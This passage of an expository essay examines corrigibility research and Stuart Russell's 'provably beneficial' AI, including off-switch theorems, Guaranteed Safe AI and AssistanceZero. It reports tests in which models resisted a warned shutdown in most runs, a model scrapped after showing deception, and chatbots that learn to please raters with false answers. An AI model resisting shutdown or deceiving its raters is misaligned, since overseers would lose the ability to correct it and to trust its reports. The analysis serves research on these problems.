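An attacker could still replace the heads. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every altered machine and environment, whether the machine will ever break the rules, because such a program could also solve the halting problem. Testing over a limited number of steps is possible, but the test in the proof passes any machine whose estimated failure rate is below a quarter, so a machine that broke the rules in one run out of ten would normally pass.

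Carey's small verified module, described earlier, needs fewer parts of the machine to be correct than Nayebi's design does. Nayebi's design depends on the machine's own objectives, but it addresses why the rest of the machine would have an incentive to keep the safeguard, which Carey's module leaves open.

### Strict priority and its cost

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that giving obedience a finite weight doesn't ensure that a machine will obey. If obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 100 points and each further booking is worth 1, a machine that expects to make more than 100 bookings will disobey. They propose *lexical priority*, in which no amount of task reward can outweigh the instruction. They also want the priority to depend on the person's instruction, so that the machine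 doesn't shut down when she wants it to keep working. They say that this dependence is hard to learn from preference data.

Nayebi's weights avoid the problem in one round because the task reward is bounded. Strict priority has a weakness when the machine learns its objectives. If two options should tie on the top objective, an error of a millionth in the machine's estimate decides between them, however much they differ on everything else. With weights, differences on the other objectives can outweigh a small error.

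*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert an existing goal into one that accepts updates. The converted goal meets the requirements to obey the shutdown button and not interfere with it, and an extension covers successors. In other respects, the converted goal's quality depends on the goal the designers started with.

Thorstad's main concern with built-in deference is how much it can make an agent give up. Thorstad examines a design by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives so that they wouldn't resist shutdown. In a small grid world, an agent could collect more coins by pressing a button that extended the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent tends to press it, but Cullen's agents chose at random between the short game and the long one. They would do the same however many coins the longer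 game offered, so there is no limit to how many they could give up.

Thorstad also questions how much evidence there is that machines need such measures. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) by warning them that their next request would shut them down. The models kept solving maths problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs even when told that this instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to request the next task, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. None of the tasks could have caused serious harm, so the tests don't show what a model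 would do if it had a strong reason to continue.

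## What "provably beneficial" has been taken to claim

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and Fortune (2026) still described it as advocating "provably beneficial" AI systems. The phrase has shifted in meaning over that period. Russell has used it for a theorem he hoped to prove, a result about the off-switch game, and a whole approach to designing machines.

### The theorem Russell wanted

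Russell's January 2017 slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, give the centre's purpose as to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". The centre's current topics include safety margins for a machine that may not know about some of the things people value, so it was considering missing goals from the start.

In other slides from that month, Russell stated the theorem he wanted to prove: "The human is provably better off with the robot." He planned to define a formal problem F, assume that the machine solves F arbitrarily well, and prove that any such machine benefits the person. If F is an assistance game, it includes a model of the human. If that model is wrong, a more capable machine will solve F better without correcting the model.

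By 2019, Russell was presenting two theorems beside a diagram of the off-switch game. The first is that the robot has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off, and the second is that the robot is provably beneficial. The second follows if the person never makes mistakes, because a robot that defers to her then never leaves her worse off than she would be without it.

"Better off" can also mean better off on average. By that standard, the hotel assistant in Russell's example is beneficial even if it books without asking. Its owner gains 10 on average, although she is worse off four times in ten and would gain an average of 18 if it asked.

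### Mathematical guarantees in *Human Compatible*

In *Human Compatible*, Russell sketches a theorem he would like researchers to prove eventually. It concerns a machine with specified components and learning algorithms, connected to the world in a specified way. If the theorem held, the machine's behaviour would, with very high probability, be very nearly as good for humans as the best possible from any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities. This would be true however intelligent the components became.

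Russell does not ask for a proof that the machine behaves optimally, because that is almost certainly computationally impossible. He says "very high probability" and "very close" because that is typically the strongest guarantee possible for machines that learn. This is still a much stronger claim than the one from 2017. The assistant that books without asking makes its owner better off on average, but it falls 8 points short of what it could achieve by asking. He adds that researchers are a long way from proving such a theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world.

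He also acknowledges that if a theorem's axioms are false in the real world, "you've proved something about an imaginary world". Engineers can work with false axioms because they know how inaccurate the axioms can be before the results become unreliable. For example, an engineer may calculate the forces in a structure as if a steel beam were rigid, and the calculation is accurate enough if those forces would bend a real beam only slightly. Engineers remove unrealistic assumptions until they trust the remaining ones, then test the result, though a test proves nothing about other circumstances.

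Designers mostly lack a way to check that a nearly correct model of a person will lead to a nearly correct inferred reward. Hong and colleagues supplied one for human models that are strongly log-concave, but Skalse and Abate showed that an error in the discount rate, however small, can make a very different reward fit the same behaviour.

Russell's other example is cryptography. A proof that a code is secure may assume that an attacker sees only the messages, and attackers have got round such proofs by measuring how long a computer takes or how much power it draws. Theorems about AI usually assume that the machine's program is separate from the world it acts on, but a real machine runs on hardware in that world and might alter that hardware.

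### What he leaves unsolved about people

The book treats understanding human behaviour as an open problem for psychology and neuroscience as much as for AI. People are nearly always in the middle of some larger plan, and they never consider most of the actions open to them. When the traveller books a hotel, she is carrying out a decision to attend a conference, which is part of a decision about her career. Her booking doesn't show that she weighed the hotel against staying at home or changing jobs. A person may also rate an experience differently during it and afterwards, and the machine would have to know which rating to act on. For preferences that change over time, Russell suggests learning which kinds of change a person would accept, though what they would accept can change too.

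The off-switch game counts only one person's payoff, so it leaves out a further difficulty that arises when a machine's actions affect several people. Suppose Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan. An assistant that serves only Harriet might arrange for Ivan to be even later. This would benefit Harriet, and she would approve the plan if asked. Laws against such behaviour would have loopholes, and a very capable machine would find them. If assistants instead weighed everyone's welfare equally, they would leave their owners to help people in greater need, and nobody would buy one. Russell calls this the Somalia problem.

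His 2019 slides include one partial answer, from work with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai. When people who share a machine disagree about the future, the weight on each person's preferences should grow with the accuracy of that person's predictions. Suppose two people start with equal weight, and one thinks the chance of rain is 80% while the other thinks it is 20%. If it rains, their weights become 80% and 20%. Both can accept this rule in advance because each expects to be proved right. The rule doesn't determine the starting weights. The slides also propose ignoring preferences such as sadism and envy, a moral choice that observing behaviour could not justify by itself.

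### The phrase since 2020

In 2020, Russell used "provably beneficial AI" in public talks as the name of a design approach. AI for Good's *Is ‘provably beneficial’ AI possible?*, a report on his keynote at a United Nations summit, uses it for a machine that serves preferences only the human knows, defers to her, and asks permission before taking any action. The theorems support a weaker claim, that a machine asks when it expects asking to do better than acting. Russell told the same audience that even provably beneficial AI was no panacea. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, written after his book, he called uncertainty about objectives "crucial" to building provably beneficial systems of arbitrary intelligence, which does not imply that it is sufficient.

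In 2026, Russell put more emphasis on what developers must show. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced models. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that Russell replied that slowing down was the wrong way to think about the issue. He said developers should be allowed to release a system only after showing that it has the necessary safety properties, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must.

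Soon afterwards, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed deception and other misalignment. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian account of that interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he began speaking of aligning machines' goals with people's in 2014 and now regrets the term. He thinks the term leads people to imagine a machine that knows exactly what they want, and he calls that unattainable. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as a single step after which people can leave the system to run on its own.

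This fits his principle that machines should start out uncertain, but fits the theorem in *Human Compatible* less well. The best machine with given resources might happen to have the right preferences built in, so a machine that comes very close to it would have to learn nearly everything that matters about those preferences. The 2017 claim, that the person is better off with the machine, is easier to reconcile with it.

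Russell no longer seems to rely on a machine's incentives alone. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with ERR Novaator, part of Estonia's public broadcaster, he still proposes AI that is never completely certain of its goal, but he also wants a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous model could not crack, disable or delete by copying itself. A machine that met the assumptions of the off-switch theorem would have no reason to attack such a code. In his 2019 slides, Russell called provably beneficial AI "possible and desirable", but in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* he asks how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves, and says a positive answer seems "extraordinarily difficult" to find.

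### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that any proof that AI systems always defer to people, or benefit them in some other way, has to assume something about how the systems make decisions and what they can find out. Researchers can prove interesting guarantees from strong assumptions, such as that a system has perfect access to people's preferences and is certain to update by Bayes' rule, but many real systems may not meet those assumptions. Weaker assumptions cover more systems but prove little. Neth allows that some set of assumptions might be weak enough to cover almost every plausible system and strong enough to prove something interesting, but we know so little about future systems that it is unclear whether anyone can find one.

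Russell's formal problem F suggests a reply to the part of this that concerns the machine. Developers decide what to build, so they can treat an assumption about the machine as an instruction to build only machines that solve F. Neth answers that exact Bayesian updating is intractable, so developers could at best approximate such a machine. This reply doesn't work for assumptions about humans, since developers don't design the people their machines will serve.

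How reliable a person's answers must be for asking to help depends on how uncertain the machine is. A hotel assistant that is unsure enough about the hotel does better by asking even if nearly a third of the answers mislead it, but a more confident assistant does better only if no more than about 1% do. A moderate assumption about the person therefore gives a useful guarantee only when combined with an assumption about the machine's prior.

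### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Russell joined sixteen other researchers in a proposal that puts these assumptions in the open. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want safety-critical AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, because testing can miss serious failures. Their scheme has three parts, and people enter each of them:

| Component | What it does | Where people come in |
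|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what the system's outputs will do to the world | It often has to predict how people will behave |
| Safety specification | Defines mathematically which effects are acceptable | Terms such as "harm" and "beneficial" depend on what people value |
| Verifier | Proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the chance that it doesn't, relative to the world model | It has to cover every kind of human behaviour that the world model allows |

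Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, since such a model would itself amount to a human-level AI. They suggest that the world model instead include a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and that the verifier check all of them.

This works well for some specifications. For example, a verifier could show that the hotel assistant never pays for a room the traveller hasn't approved, whatever she does. It works less well for "beneficial". Suppose the assistant believes that U lies between −40 and 60, and the world model allows the traveller to answer in any way at all. In the worst case she approves every bad hotel and rejects every good one, which gives an average loss of 8. Booking without asking guarantees an average gain of 10, because it doesn't depend on her answers,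 so the assistant that ignores her has the better guarantee. If the model instead includes the assumption that each of her answers is wrong at most 10% of the time, asking guarantees an average gain of at least 15.4. All these guarantees depend on the assistant's belief about U being correct.

The scheme includes assistance games as one source of specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a "natural choice" would be to require the AI to be provably beneficial to the human. A verifier must then check that a particular system is beneficial, whereas in Russell's 2019 slides benefit followed from optimal play. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the check may require assumptions about how a person's behaviour relates to her preferences, and that the difficulties of learning rewards apply here too.

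They also show how doubt about the world model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. The bound is useful only if ε is trustworthy, and a trustworthy ε is hard to get for a model of a person.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself need an accurate world model, so building one must be possible. That is a fair point about predicting what people will do, but it doesn't extend to what they want, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, perfect predictions are compatible with every reward function. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring a system for signs that its world model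 is wrong and switching to a backup if they appear, but a wrong account of someone's goals may give no such sign.

Several of their near-term examples need almost no account of human preferences, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Their specification for a household robot, by contrast, includes adapting to a person's special needs.

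### An assistance game at scale, without a guarantee

AssistanceZero, the program by Laidlaw and colleagues that handles more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, is the closest thing to a working system built on Russell's theory. It helps a person build a house in a small world based on Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Only the person sees the plan of the house. Both gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake.

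Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Early in training, placing blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

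AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating sequences of moves. Such a search requires predicting each move's reward and what will happen next, and here both depend on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict, from everything that has happened so far, which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and the search uses these predictions. In simulation, a simulated person, modelled by imitation, completed 71% of the house alone with 200 placements and removals. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 80% and the simulated person needed 158. The assistant built 27% of the house itself, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

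The simulated person was based on data from five people building houses in 18 sessions, nine of which included an expert helper. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, four of which appear here. The middle column measures how badly each model predicted the actions of people building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
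|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained to plan with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The noisily rational model, the usual assumption in the theory, predicted people worst of the eight models and built far too fast. Pure imitation predicted people best but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the model that combines imitation with planning, which led to assistants that also worked well with the other human models.

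The researchers then tested AssistanceZero with real people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate that helper. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others like them. The imitation assistant was a weak baseline because it had learned from only nine sessions with the helper, and the study did not compare AssistanceZero with the full method that developers use for chatbots.

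The task's setup satisfies some of the theorems' hardest premises. The researchers show the participant the goal, so she knows it exactly. The goal never changes, and it is a pattern of blocks, which is just what the assistant's network predicts. Because the researchers had chosen the house, they could also score every training session correctly, which no one can do for a traveller's preferences. Even in this favourable setting, Laidlaw and colleagues claim no guarantee. AssistanceZero learns an approximate best reply to an approximate human model, and no theorem bounds how badly it might do with someone unlike that model. The game has no off switch, so it doesn't test whether the assistant would let itself be shut down.

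### How developers train today's models

Laidlaw and colleagues described the dominant method for general AI assistants in 2025. Developers first train a network to predict large amounts of text, then train it to imitate good answers, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or a variant of it, to teach it to give answers that people rate highly.

The theorems don't cover a model trained in this way. In an assistance game, the machine receives the person's true reward, but here it receives a score based on ratings, so an answer that fools the rater scores as well as one that deserves its rating. Russell makes a similar complaint in the Estonian interview, where he says that chatbots learn to please their users, even with false answers. The theorems also assume a machine that keeps probabilities over what the person might want. Training on single answers gives a model no reason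 to do this, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that such training discourages clarifying questions. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer obviously corresponds to the decision rule in the proofs.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell ruled out applying his approach to a finished machine that nobody understands. If the task were to control a highly intelligent black box, he wrote, "we would be toast". The proofs are meant for machines designed around the assistance game from the start, so they don't cover today's models. This doesn't show that today's models resist correction, but it leaves testing as the main source of evidence about whether they do.

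Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to bring language models closer to the theory. The model and the user would play an assistance game by exchanging messages, with a written task description as the hidden goal. A second language model would play the user, and a third would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still lose points with the judge, and one that was unsure of the task would gain by asking. Laidlaw and colleagues have not built this system. Its human model would be a language model's imitation of a person, and its "true" reward would be the judge's score, so a proof that the assistant did well in the game would be a proof about those two models.
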